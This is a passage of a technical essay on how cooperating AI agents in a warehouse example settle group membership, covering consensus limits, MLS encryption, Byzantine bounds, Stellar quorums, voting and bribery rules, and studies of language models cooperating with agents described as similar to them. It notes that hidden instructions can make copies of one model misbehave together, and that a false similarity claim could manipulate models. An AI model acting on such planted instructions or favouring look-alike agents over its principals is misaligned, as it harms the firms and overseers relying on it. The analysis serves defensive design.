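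Schiper and Toueg, in *From Set Membership to Group Membership*, give a short proof that no algorithm always works for a group of two. Suppose one did. If Birch's scheduler has crashed and Alder's asks to remove it, Alder's must eventually install a view containing only itself, and Birch's must do the same if Alder's has crashed. Now suppose both are running, each asks to remove the other, and the network delays all their messages until both have acted. Neither can distinguish this from a crash of the other, so each installs a view containing only itself. These views contradict each other, so the algorithm does not always work. Requiring a majority would avoid the contradiction, but one is not a majority of two, so the surviving scheduler would wait forever after a real crash.

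For larger groups, Schiper and Toueg show that a working membership algorithm could settle any yes-or-no question. Members in favour would ask to remove Alder's scheduler, members against would ask to remove Birch's, and the first change to the list would give the answer. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no procedure without random choices can guarantee such a decision if even one member may crash. The difficulty comes from agreeing on changes to the list, not from tracking who is alive, and Schiper and Toueg point out that a shared list of unsold seats on a flight would have the same problem.

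This result is less limiting in practice, because real networks do not delay messages forever. Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that lengthens its timeout for a member each time it finds it has suspected that member wrongly. On many networks, the false suspicions eventually stop for long enough for the members to reach a decision, provided that a majority of them is working. If the false suspicions never stop, the members may fail to decide, but they will not make contradictory decisions. This usually suits the docks, where a delay does less harm than a double booking. Members can also get around the result by making random choices. Franceschetti and Bruck, in *A Possible Solution to the Impossible Membership Problem*, instead weaken the requirements, asking members to keep a consistent history of their views.

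Schiper and Toueg also separate the decision to remove a member from the agreement on the resulting list. Removing a member by mistake is disruptive, so the timeout for removal should be long, often tens of seconds. The timeout for replacing an unresponsive coordinator can be much shorter, because a mistake there only means that a different coordinator takes over. A small set of 2*f* + 1 servers can keep the list for the whole group and survive *f* crashes. Members can also ask to remove an agent for reasons other than a crash, such as a lost security clearance.

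### Tying the list to the group's keys

An agent removed from a group may still receive the group's messages, and it can read them if it has the keys. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard for encrypted group messaging, addresses this by changing the keys whenever the membership changes. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, specifies MLS for groups of two to thousands whose members may not all be online at once. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, defines a group as the set of clients that know its shared secret.

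MLS divides the group's history into epochs, which resemble numbered views. Alder's scheduler can remove the haulier's bot by sending a Commit, a signed message that carries out one or more proposed changes and starts the next epoch. The remaining members can derive a new secret from the Commit, but the bot can't, so it can't read new messages. It can still read messages it received earlier.

MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a tree to avoid encrypting the new secret separately for each one. Each member knows the secrets on the path from its own leaf to the top. The sender of the Commit replaces secrets that the bot knew and encrypts the new ones for whole branches of the tree. In a full tree of 1,024 members, this takes about ten encryptions instead of more than 1,000. Members also use a fingerprint of the tree to calculate the new secret, so two members with different lists get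 different keys and can't decrypt each other's messages. This at least reveals the disagreement.

Even with the keys, members still have to agree on which Commit to apply. If Alder's and Birch's schedulers each send one in the same epoch, the group has to choose between them or it will split into two groups with different secrets. The service that delivers the messages can often settle the order. Beurdouche and colleagues note that even a malicious delivery service can't read the messages or add itself to the group. However, it may be able to block a Commit, so a member the others wanted to remove could stay. Members must place more trust in the service that vouches for their identities, because an attacker who takes it over could impersonate them.

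MLS also doesn't specify who should be a member. By default, any member can add or remove others, and each application has to set its own rules about this. If the warehouse agents had no such rules, the unknown bot that asked for Alder's bookings would only need to persuade one of the five to add it.

### Members that lie

A Byzantine member may behave in any way at all, including lying differently to different peers. It could tell Alder's scheduler that dock 4 is Alder's and tell Birch's that it is Birch's. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group of *n* members can reach agreement despite *f* Byzantine members only if

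*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

On a network that can delay messages, the bound follows from a counting argument. The *f* Byzantine members may stay silent, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f* members. But the silent members might be honest and slow, in which case up to *f* of those who answered may be lying. Any two sets of *n* − *f* members overlap in at least *n* − 2*f*. To prevent contradictory decisions, the overlap must include at least one honest member, who won't support both. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. With one liar among four members, any two sets of three share at least two members, at least one of them honest. With only three members, two sets of two may share only the liar. Signatures relax the bound if messages always arrive within a known time, but not if they can be arbitrarily late.

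The bound limits the number of faulty members, whatever the cause. Engineers often choose *f* on the assumption that members fail independently, and copies undermine that assumption. A group of ten agents that decides by seven votes can tolerate three Byzantine members, since 10 = 3 × 3 + 1. If four of the ten are copies and a document containing hidden instructions makes all four misbehave, the group has four Byzantine members and would need 13 members to tolerate them. The four copies can vote with three of the honest agents to give dock 4 to Alder and with the other three to give it to Birch, so both decisions get the required seven votes.

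Sharing a model can also make such a failure far more likely. If ten agents each had an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of four or more being faulty at once would be about two in a million. But if four of them run the same model, and a flaw that affects every copy has a 1% chance of appearing, the chance is at least 1%, about 5,000 times higher.

One precaution is to let no more than three of the ten members use the same model. A limit of two would be safer, because the group can't tolerate any other fault while three members are misbehaving. Either limit is hard to enforce when agents call models on other companies' servers, because members may not be able to verify which model a peer is using. Different models may also obey the same hidden instructions, which would make the members less independent than the number of models suggests.

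### Stellar: each node names whom it trusts

The Byzantine bound also requires the members to know *n*, so somebody has to settle the member list first. Stellar, a public payment network, does without a common list. Each node, a computer that helps agree on payments, chooses one or more quorum slices, which are sets of nodes, including itself, whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is a set of nodes that contains at least one slice for every node in it, so its members can reach a decision without agreement from any other node.

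Here is how that might look with four of the warehouse agents:

| Agent | Its only slice |
|---|---|
| Alder's scheduler | Alder, Birch, supplier |
| Birch's scheduler | Birch, supplier, haulier |
| Supplier's agent | Birch, supplier, haulier |
| Haulier's bot | Birch, supplier, haulier |

Birch, the supplier and the haulier form a quorum. Alder's slice is not a quorum, because Birch and the supplier both also need the haulier. The smallest quorum that includes Alder is all four agents, so Alder depends on the haulier's bot even though Alder never named it. Every agent's choices determine who is in the group, and no agent can work out the full membership from its own slice alone.

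This freedom lets the nodes choose slices that split them into two groups. Suppose Alder's scheduler and the supplier's agent trust only each other, and Birch's scheduler and the haulier's bot trust only each other. Each pair is then a quorum. The first pair can give dock 4 to Alder while the second gives it to Birch, and both decisions are final under the rules, even though no agent has lied or crashed and the network is working.

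To prevent this, every two quorums must have at least one node in common. Birch's scheduler could ensure this by adding the supplier to its slice. Any quorum that includes Birch would then need the supplier, which needs Alder, so Birch and the haulier could no longer decide alone. But the two sides would be connected only through the supplier's agent. If that agent is Byzantine, it can support one decision to Alder and the other to Birch, and falsely tell Birch that it no longer needs Alder's agreement. Birch can protect itself against this by adding Alder to its slice as well. With either change, Birch and the haulier can decide nothing while Alder or the supplier is offline.

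## Membership decided by the members: nominations, votes and coalitions of choice

In Stellar, each node decides only which other nodes it will rely on. Agents can also pool their opinions about who belongs and use a rule to turn them into one member list. Economists call this group identification. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) posed the problem for human groups such as nations in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*. Each individual says whether each person, including themselves, belongs, and the rule has to produce a group from any combination of answers.

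Suppose the five warehouse agents need a smaller team to rearrange the docks when lorries arrive late. Each agent says which of the five are fit for the job:

| Opinion held by | Alder | Birch | Supplier | Haulier | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's scheduler | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Birch's scheduler | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier's agent | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Haulier's bot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
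| Gate controller | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Under the simplest rule, self-declaration, an agent is a member if it says it is. The team would then consist of Alder's scheduler, Birch's scheduler and the haulier's bot, although no other agent rates that bot as fit to join.

### What self-declaration has in its favour

Kasher and Rubinstein list five conditions that a rule might reasonably meet:

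- **Consensus:** an agent that everyone names is in, and an agent that nobody names is out.
- **Symmetry:** if two agents are in matching positions in the table of opinions, both are in or both are out.
- **Monotonicity:** an extra yes never removes a member, and an extra no never admits an outsider.
- **Independence:** whether an agent is in depends only on the opinions about it and on which other agents are in.
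- **The liberal principle:** if any agent says it belongs, the group is not empty, and if any agent says it doesn't belong, the group does not include everyone.

They prove that self-declaration is the only rule that meets all five. Suppose another rule met them but left out the haulier's bot, which says it belongs. By monotonicity, the bot would still be out if every other agent said it didn't belong. Let *M* be the members in that case. Suppose the opinions then change so that the bot and each agent in *M* name only themselves, and the other agents name nobody. Consensus keeps those other agents out. The bot and the agents in *M* are in matching positions, so they are all in or all out, and the liberal principle rules out an empty group, so they are all in. But the opinions about the bot have not changed, and neither has anyone else's membership, so by independence the bot should still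 be out, which is a contradiction. A mirror-image argument covers agents that say they don't belong.

Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a logical exercise and do not recommend self-declaration. Anyone who dislikes the rule can look for a condition to give up, and for the warehouse the obvious candidate is the liberal principle. Kasher and Rubinstein suggest that fairness may require something like that principle in political groups but not in professional ones, and a team that rearranges docks is closer to a professional group. Under self-declaration, the unknown bot that asked for Alder's bookings could join the team just by saying that it belonged.

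Other reasonable conditions lead to dictatorship. Suppose everyone agrees that at least one agent must be in the team and at least one must stay out, and that the rule may judge each agent only by the opinions about that agent. Kasher and Rubinstein show that the only rules of this kind that respect consensus let one fixed agent choose the team. Majority voting fails, for example, when three agents name {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Each agent then has two votes out of three, so nobody stays out.

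### Consent rules

Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, describe a range of rules between self-declaration and majority voting. Each rule accepts an agent's opinion about its own membership if at least *s* agents, including itself, share that opinion, and otherwise adopts the opposite one. Setting *s* = 1 gives self-declaration. In a group of five, *s* = 3 gives an ordinary majority vote, and *s* = 2 is equivalent to giving each agent three votes on its own membership and one on each other agent's.

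The 2003 article of the same name calls these consent rules. In their general form, they have two thresholds:

- An agent that says it belongs is in if at least *s* agents, including itself, say so. Otherwise it is out.
- An agent that says it doesn't belong is out if at least *t* agents, including itself, say so. Otherwise it is in.

The thresholds can't both be very high. Samet and Schmeidler require *s* + *t* ≤ *n* + 2 for a group of *n*, because otherwise an agent could get in by declaring itself unfit. With five agents and *s* = *t* = 4, an agent with three yeses, including its own, is out. If it changes its own answer to no, it gets in, because it has only three objections and exclusion requires four.

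Two other rules work in rounds. The consensus-start-respecting rule, which Kasher proposed, begins with the agents that everyone names. It adds every agent that they name, then every agent that the new members name, until nobody new joins. The liberal-start-respecting rule does the same but begins with the agents that name themselves. The five rules below produce five different teams from the same opinions:

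| Rule | Team |
|---|---|
| Self-declaration (*s* = *t* = 1) | Alder, Birch, haulier |
| Consent rule, *s* = *t* = 2 | Alder, Birch, supplier |
| Consent rule, *s* = *t* = 3 | Alder, supplier |
| Consensus start | Alder, Birch, supplier, gate |
| Liberal start | All five |

Both of the stricter consent rules include the supplier's agent even though it says it is unfit, because no other agent objects. That would be a mistake if its owner has forbidden it to move other firms' lorries and the other agents don't know this. Setting *t* = 1 lets any agent decline membership. A weakness of the rounds is that, with a consensus start, they admit the gate controller solely because the supplier's agent considers it fit, although that agent doubts its own fitness.

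### How an outsider can change the outcome

*How Hard Is It to Control A Group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2016) studies an outsider who knows all the agents' opinions and wants certain agents to get into the group. The outsider can add agents, remove agents or split the selection into two stages.

With *s* = *t* = 2, the haulier's bot needs one more yes. The outsider can add an agent that names the bot, and the haulier could supply that agent itself under another name. Removing agents adds no support for the bot, but it would help the gate controller, which gets in if Alder's scheduler, Birch's scheduler and the haulier's bot are removed, because only its own objection then remains.

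A two-stage selection can even admit an agent that every agent voted against. Suppose three agents all say that nobody is fit, themselves included, and *t* = 2. In a single stage, nobody gets in. But suppose the outsider puts one agent alone in the first stage and the other two together. The lone agent faces only its own objection, which is fewer than two, so it goes through. The other two reject themselves and each other, so neither goes through. In the second stage the lone agent again faces only its own objection, so it becomes the sole member.

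*The Complexity of Bribery and Control in Group Identification* (Erdélyi, Reger and Yang, 2017) adds bribery, in which the outsider pays an agent and dictates all its opinions. *Microbribery in Group Identification* (Erdélyi and Yang, 2026) covers an outsider who pays for each changed opinion separately. The table gives the results for getting chosen agents into the group. "Immune" means that the method can never work. "Hard" means NP-hard. No known algorithm finds the best attack quickly for every large group, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

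| Method | *s* = *t* = 1 | *s* = 2, *t* = 1 | *s* = *t* = 2 | *s*, *t* ≥ 3 | Consensus start | Liberal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add agents | Immune | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Remove agents | Immune | Immune | Easy | Hard | Easy | Immune |
| Two stages | Immune | Immune | Hard | Hard | Open in 2022 | Immune |
| Bribe agents | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Buy single opinions | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |

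Removal becomes hard when *t* rises from 2 to 3 because the outsider can then choose whom to remove. With *t* = 2, a target that calls itself unfit can't get in while anyone else objects, so the outsider has to remove every other objector. With *t* = 3, one other objector can stay. If there are many targets and each objector objects to several of them, the outsider has to find a combination of removals that works for all of them, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

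The last two rows have a similar explanation. Under a consent rule, opinions about one agent never affect whether another is selected, so an outsider buying single opinions can find the lowest price for each target separately and add up the prices. Bribing a whole agent changes its opinions of all the targets at once, so the outsider again faces overlapping choices. When selection works in rounds, even one bought opinion can bring in an agent that then brings in several others. Bribing whole agents is easy under round-based rules, because one suitable agent can name every target.

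Erdélyi and colleagues also prove that keeping an agent out under thresholds *s* and *t* is the same problem as getting it in under *t* and *s* with every yes and no reversed. When both thresholds are 3 or more, every kind of adding, removing, splitting and agent-bribing in their study is therefore hard under consent rules, whether the aim is to get an agent in or keep it out. They conclude that consent rules resist manipulation better than the rules that work in rounds.

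That conclusion is right, but hardness is not the best reason for it. In a group of five, an outsider can try all 32 subsets of agents. Yang and Dimitrov found methods for adding and removing agents that are fast even in large groups, provided there are only a few targets. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (Junker, 2022), a survey of these results, shows how much difficulty depends on the assumptions. Bribery with *t* = 1 is easy if *s* is a fixed number, but hard if *s* can grow with the group. An attacker who wants one bot admitted usually has no hard problem to solve. With *s* = *t* = 3, the haulier's bot needs two more yes votes, which can come from any two agents the haulier can bribe or add.

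The number of agents an outsider must win over is a better guide. *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (Boehmer et al., 2020) describes the bribery problem in these terms. Under a consent rule, the designers can raise that number by raising the thresholds. With a liberal start, one bribe is enough however large the group, because the bribed agent can name itself and every target. With a consensus start, one bribed agent that names nobody leaves no agent with unanimous support, so the group is empty. Self-declaration is immune to adding, removing and splitting, but this gives little protection because a dishonest agent can get in without any help.

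### Dividing the gains

These rules don't account for what an agent gains from joining. Agents that form a group for profit must also agree on how to share the profit, and an agent that dislikes its share may leave. Game theorists describe this with a function *v*, which gives the amount each possible coalition can earn by itself.

Suppose Alder, Birch and the supplier can save money by sharing lorries. Alone, none of them saves anything. Alder and Birch together save £60 a day, Alder and the supplier £40, and Birch and the supplier £20. All three together save £90. A division of the £90 is in the core if no coalition could do better by leaving. Giving Alder £10, Birch £40 and the supplier £40 is not in the core, because Alder and Birch get £50 between them and could save £60 without the supplier.

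The core may contain many divisions or none. If each pair of agents could save £60 and all three together only £72, the core would be empty. Each pair would need at least £60 to stay, and since every agent is in two pairs, the three shares would have to add up to at least £90. With only £72 to divide, some pair could always gain by dropping the third agent.

The Shapley value always gives exactly one division. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which it raises the total. An agent's share is its average credit over all possible orders:

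φ(*i*) = average over all *n*! orders of [ *v*(agents before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(agents before *i*) ]

With the original £90, the six orders give:

| Order of joining | Alder | Birch | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, supplier | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Alder, supplier, Birch | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Birch, Alder, supplier | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Birch, supplier, Alder | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Supplier, Alder, Birch | 40 | 50 | 0 |
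| Supplier, Birch, Alder | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **30** | **20** |

This division is also in the core, but a division by Shapley value is not always. In the £72 example, the Shapley value gives each agent £24, but any two could leave and have £30 each. A group that divides its gains by contribution can therefore still break up.

### Choosing companions

Sometimes there is no money to divide, and an agent cares only about which others are in its group. Game theorists call this a hedonic game. Suppose Alder's scheduler would rather work with Birch's than with the supplier's agent, Birch's would rather work with the supplier's agent than with Alder's, and the supplier's agent would rather work with Alder's than with Birch's. Each prefers any partner to working alone, but would rather work alone than in a group of three. If Alder's and Birch's schedulers pair up, Birch's will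 leave for the supplier's agent, which is alone and will accept. The supplier's agent will then leave for Alder's, and Alder's for Birch's. No division into groups is stable, so agents that kept following their preferences would keep changing partners.

Single agents changing groups cannot cause this if each agent values a group by adding up the values it places on the other members, and any two agents value each other equally. Each move that benefits the agent making it then raises the total value within the groups. There are only finitely many ways to divide the agents into groups, so the moves must eventually stop. A designer who sets the agents' goals could make them value each other equally, but agents working for different firms may have no reason to do so.

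Voting on the whole division can also produce contradictory results. Suppose one of three agents wants all three together, another wants only agents 1 and 2 together, and the last wants only agents 2 and 3 together. Majorities then want 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but 1 and 3 apart, and no division satisfies all three. Kasher and Rubinstein consider rules that decide whether two agents belong together only from the opinions about that pair, and that follow any unanimous opinion that a pair belongs together. The only such rules are oligarchies, in which two agents share a group exactly when every member of some fixed set of agents says they should.

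The number of possible divisions also grows very fast. Three agents can form groups in 5 ways, five agents in 52, ten in 115,975 and twenty in about 52 trillion. A program can find the division with the highest total value without checking each one. It finds the best way to divide every small set of agents first, then uses those results to divide larger sets. This takes roughly 3^*n* steps for *n* agents, or about 3.5 billion for twenty. But the program needs a value for every coalition, and ten agents can form 1,023 of them. If the only way to value a coalition is to have its members plan a week of deliveries, finding those values may take much longer than the search.

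### Collecting twice under two names

The Shapley value divides gains among the names on a list, and in an open network one party may hold several names. The effect of this is easiest to see in a weighted voting game. Each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. A winning coalition is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, so in each order of joining, all the credit goes to the player who brings the total up to the quota.

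Suppose the quota is 6 and Alder, Birch and the supplier each have weight 2. All three must agree, so the credit always goes to whoever joins last. Each is last in a third of the possible joining orders, so each gets 1/3. If Alder splits its weight equally between two agents, the coalition needs all four players, and each is last in a quarter of the orders. Alder now collects 1/2 in total, although it contributes nothing more, and Birch and the supplier fall to 1/4 each. If Alder split its weight among ten names, it would collect 10/12.

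*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies this kind of manipulation. A split can also backfire. If the quota is 5 and the weights are still 2, 2 and 2, all three players must agree, and each gets 1/3. If Alder splits in two, Birch and the supplier need only one of Alder's names to win. Each name gets the credit only when it joins third, after Birch and the supplier, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so Alder's total drops to 1/6. Two small agents in this game would therefore gain by merging into one.

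These two examples are the extremes for three players. If one of *n* players splits in two, its total share can grow by a factor of at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1.5 for three players and never reaches 2. It can shrink to no less than 2/(*n* + 1) of the original, which is half for three players. The gain is limited because each new name can tip the result only at a point in the order where the whole player would have tipped it, so a second name only gives the player another chance to be at such a point.

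In large games, it is computationally hard to decide whether a player can gain by splitting into several names. As with bribery, this offers little protection in simple cases. When a decision has to be unanimous, a player can see without calculation that using more names gives it a larger share, provided every name is needed to reach the quota.

The computer scientist Makoto Yokoo and colleagues proposed a different defence for open networks. They define a coalition's value by its skills or resources, whoever supplies them, and look for ways to divide the gains that never reward an agent for using extra names or hiding a skill. Their proposals include an anonymity-proof core and an anonymity-proof Shapley value. A crude version for the voting game would be to pay each player by weight. Alder would then get 2/6 under any number of names. This removes the reason to split, but the payments do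 not reflect how much each player's agreement matters. With a quota of 6 and weights of 4, 1 and 1, all three players must agree, yet one would get four times as much as either of the others.

Such defences also depend on someone checking what each agent contributes. The operator can count Alder's lorries, and Alder can't double them by registering a second agent. But if the operator gives every registered agent one vote, Alder gains a real second vote by registering again, and any formula for dividing the gains must treat that vote as if someone else held it.

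## Recognising one's own kind: tags, similarity and copies of the same model

An agent with no credentials to check or member list to consult can still choose to help agents that resemble it. Alder's scheduler might give way at the docks to any agent whose messages or bookings are like its own, expecting the same in return. Biologists found the main weakness of this policy long before anyone built such agents.

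### The green beard

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton described a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them recognise the mark in others, and makes them help those who have it. Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), made the mark a green beard, and such genes are now called green-beard genes. The gene can spread even though helping reduces the helper's own chances of reproducing, because the help goes to other carriers of the gene. The carriers need not be close relatives or ever meet again.

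Impostors threaten this scheme. If a mutation produces the beard without the helpfulness, its carriers receive help without giving any. They therefore leave more offspring than the helpful carriers do, and eventually a beard no longer predicts helpfulness. The scheme works only while the mark can't occur without the behaviour. In software it usually can, since copying a name, a phrase or a style of writing takes almost no effort.

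### Tags in a simulation

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod simulated marks of this kind in *Evolution of Cooperation without Reciprocity* (2001). Each of 100 agents had a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of zero or more. Agent *A* donated to agent *B* if

|tag(*A*) − tag(*B*)| ≤ tolerance(*A*)

If Alder has a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.03, it donates to Birch, whose tag is 0.52. If Birch's tolerance is 0.01, Birch does not donate to Alder. Each donation lowered the giver's score by 0.1 and raised the receiver's by 1. In each generation, every agent had three chances to donate to agents picked at random. Agents with higher scores then left more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance except for occasional mutations.

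The agents had no memory and never learned who had helped them, yet about 74% of meetings led to a donation. Most of the population had the same tag or a similar one. From time to time, agents with a lower tolerance took over because they received help from neighbours they refused to help. Donations then fell until a new cluster formed.

Roberts and Sherratt objected in *Does Similarity Breed Cooperation?* (2002) that the rule had forced part of this result. Two agents with the same tag differ by zero, and no tolerance could be lower than zero, so every agent had to help others with its tag. This ruled out agents that accepted such help but refused to give it. Offspring usually inherited their parent's tag unchanged, so identical tags were common. When Roberts and Sherratt let agents refuse to help others with the same tag, cooperation collapsed.

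The reason is that an agent gains more by never donating. In a cluster where everyone helps, an agent receives about three donations per generation and makes three, for a net gain of 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. An agent with the same tag that never donates gains 3. An engineer can program a firm's own agents to always help, but not a stranger's bot that copies their tag.

### Reading the other agent's program

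Unlike a tag, a program's text is not separate from the behaviour it advertises, at least if the program on display is the one that runs. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose Alder submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Birch then does best by submitting the same text. Both firms get 3, while any other program would meet defection and get Birch at most 1. Neither firm gains by changing its program alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even if they play only once.

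Comparing text is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs different. Barasz and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to face a circle, since each waits for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle:

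1. Let *P* be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.
2. If a proof of *P* exists, both will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true.
3. The FairBots' own proof system can establish step 2, that is, "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself. So a proof of *P* exists, and both cooperate.

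A sound proof system cannot prove that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects against such a program and nobody can exploit it. Two firms could also write their FairBots quite differently and the programs would still cooperate.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists reasons why this rarely helps real agents. Full access to another agent's workings is uncommon. The method also supports many equilibria besides mutual cooperation, including some worse for both players than the ordinary outcome. A neural network that read another in full would need an input at least as large as one of the two networks, but most successful models are far larger than their inputs. Birch could also show Alder one program and run another, and remote attestation would only partly solve this problem.

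### Cooperating on a single number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* requires the agents to know much less about each other. Each agent sees only one number, which indicates how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they come from the same code.

In its main example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each owner picks a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and each gets 3.

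Now suppose Alder lowers its threshold to 0.9. Its agent then defects 20% of the time. But the gap of 0.1 between the thresholds makes the two agents less similar, so Birch's agent defects 10% of the time. As a result, Alder's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

Mutual defection is also stable. If both owners choose 0, both agents always defect, and neither owner gains by changing that choice alone. In the paper's experiments, two randomly initialised neural networks that adapted to each other in turn generally settled on defection. They reached partly cooperative outcomes only after first being trained to cooperate with copies and to defect against random opponents.

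The similarity measurement also has to be credible. An impostor that can alter it can pass as a member of the group, just as one that can fake a tag can.

### When a matching choice counts as evidence

Alder has an ordinary reason to keep its threshold high in that scheme, because lowering it causes Birch's agent to defect more often. An agent that must choose once, unseen, can't influence the other agent this way. It can only treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, which was Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. His argument assumed that similar agents would almost certainly choose alike, but it also works when agreement is less certain.

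Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma between the two schedulers, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *p* be the probability that Birch's scheduler makes the same choice as Alder's, whichever choice that is. If Alder's cooperates, it gets 3 when the choices match and 0 when they don't, so it can expect 3*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, which is *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better if

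3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, that is, if *p* > 5/7 ≈ 0.71

At *p* = 0.8, cooperating brings 2.4 on average and defecting brings 1.8. At *p* = 0.7, the averages are 2.1 and 2.2, so the scheduler should defect.

The threshold depends on what happens when similarity fails. The calculation above assumes that Birch's scheduler then does the opposite. It might instead fall back on a fixed choice:

| If Birch's scheduler does not follow suit, it | Cooperating brings | Defecting brings | Cooperate if |
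|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | 3*p* | 5 − 4*p* | *p* > 5/7 |
| cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4*p* | *p* > 1/2 |
| defects | 3*p* | 1 | *p* > 1/3 |

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, build a theory of equilibrium on a version of this idea. A player considering a switch from the group's shared strategy assumes that each similar player will make the same switch, with a probability equal to their similarity. At zero similarity, this gives the ordinary equilibrium of game theory. At full similarity, the players must choose the common strategy that is best for all of them.

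A high rate of agreement is not enough to justify any of these thresholds. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and their cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two agents that each cooperated 1.5% of the time, independently and at random, would make the same choice in 97% of games, well above 5/7. But when one cooperated, the other would join it only 1.5% of the time, so the cooperator's expected payoff would be 0.045. The 5/7 rule needs *p* to hold for an agent's rare choice as well as its usual one, and records of past agreement contain little evidence about the rare choice.

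The same figures suggest that knowing a counterpart's model is useful even to an agent built on a different model. But the agent would need to know the exact version, because cooperation between generations fell 33-fold among OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold among Google's.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they think an agent should count only what its choice causes. Similarity may help Alder's scheduler predict what Birch's scheduler will do, but Alder's scheduler can't influence that choice by cooperating. Defecting therefore still gives Alder's scheduler a better result, whatever Birch's scheduler does.

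Evidential decision theorists, who do count the correlation between the copies' choices, reply that two copies reasoning causally get 1 each, while two reasoning evidentially get 3 each. Causal decision theorists answer that the second pair did well because each had a cooperative partner, and that either copy would have got 5 by defecting.

Functional decision theory offers a third position for exact copies. Under it, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its computation wherever that computation runs. Two copies running the same computation on the same input cannot give different outputs, so neither can get the 5. This seems the best argument for cooperating with a copy, but it applies to few real agents. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt to be exact copies. Alder's and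 Birch's schedulers share a model but have different orders, so the correlation between their choices is of unknown strength.

### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues test how models behave without trying to settle the philosophical dispute. They told each of nine models that it was playing a single prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a stated similarity to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

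Six of the nine models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated fully at 100%, completing the switch between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of the samples at 80% similarity, but never at higher scores.

In their written reasoning, the models considered their own payoff throughout and mostly ignored the joint result, which suggests that they were not being generous. Arguments in the style of superrationality became more common as the score rose, reaching 96% of the samples. Most models that calculated an expected payoff assumed that a counterpart that didn't match them would defect (the last row of the table above). The effect was much weaker with more than two players.

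However, the source of the score made little difference to most models. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and, as controls, dice rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random tests as irrelevant, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the meaningless score was 100%. In the first experiment, three models had already cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. An attacker might therefore get many models to cooperate without resembling Alder's scheduler, just by sending a message that claims 90% similarity.

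Letting models judge similarity themselves does not obviously help. Kundu and colleagues asked each model to rate how similar it was to another model, based on the other's answers and explanations but without seeing its own answers. The ratings were high on every test, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which the models' actual answers agreed far less. When the models then played each other using these ratings, they usually cooperated more than they did with scores based on actual agreement on the exam. This raises joint payoffs in a laboratory, but it is less useful to an agent that needs to know whom it is dealing with.

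### Recognising their own writing

A model could also look for its own kind in the text that other agents produce. Research on whether models can do this is mixed, and *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes two of the studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could tell their own summaries from those of people and other models without special training. After further training, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Davidson and colleagues had models write questions and answers meant to identify them later, then asked each model to pick out its own answer. None did so consistently, and the models seemed to choose whichever answer was best.

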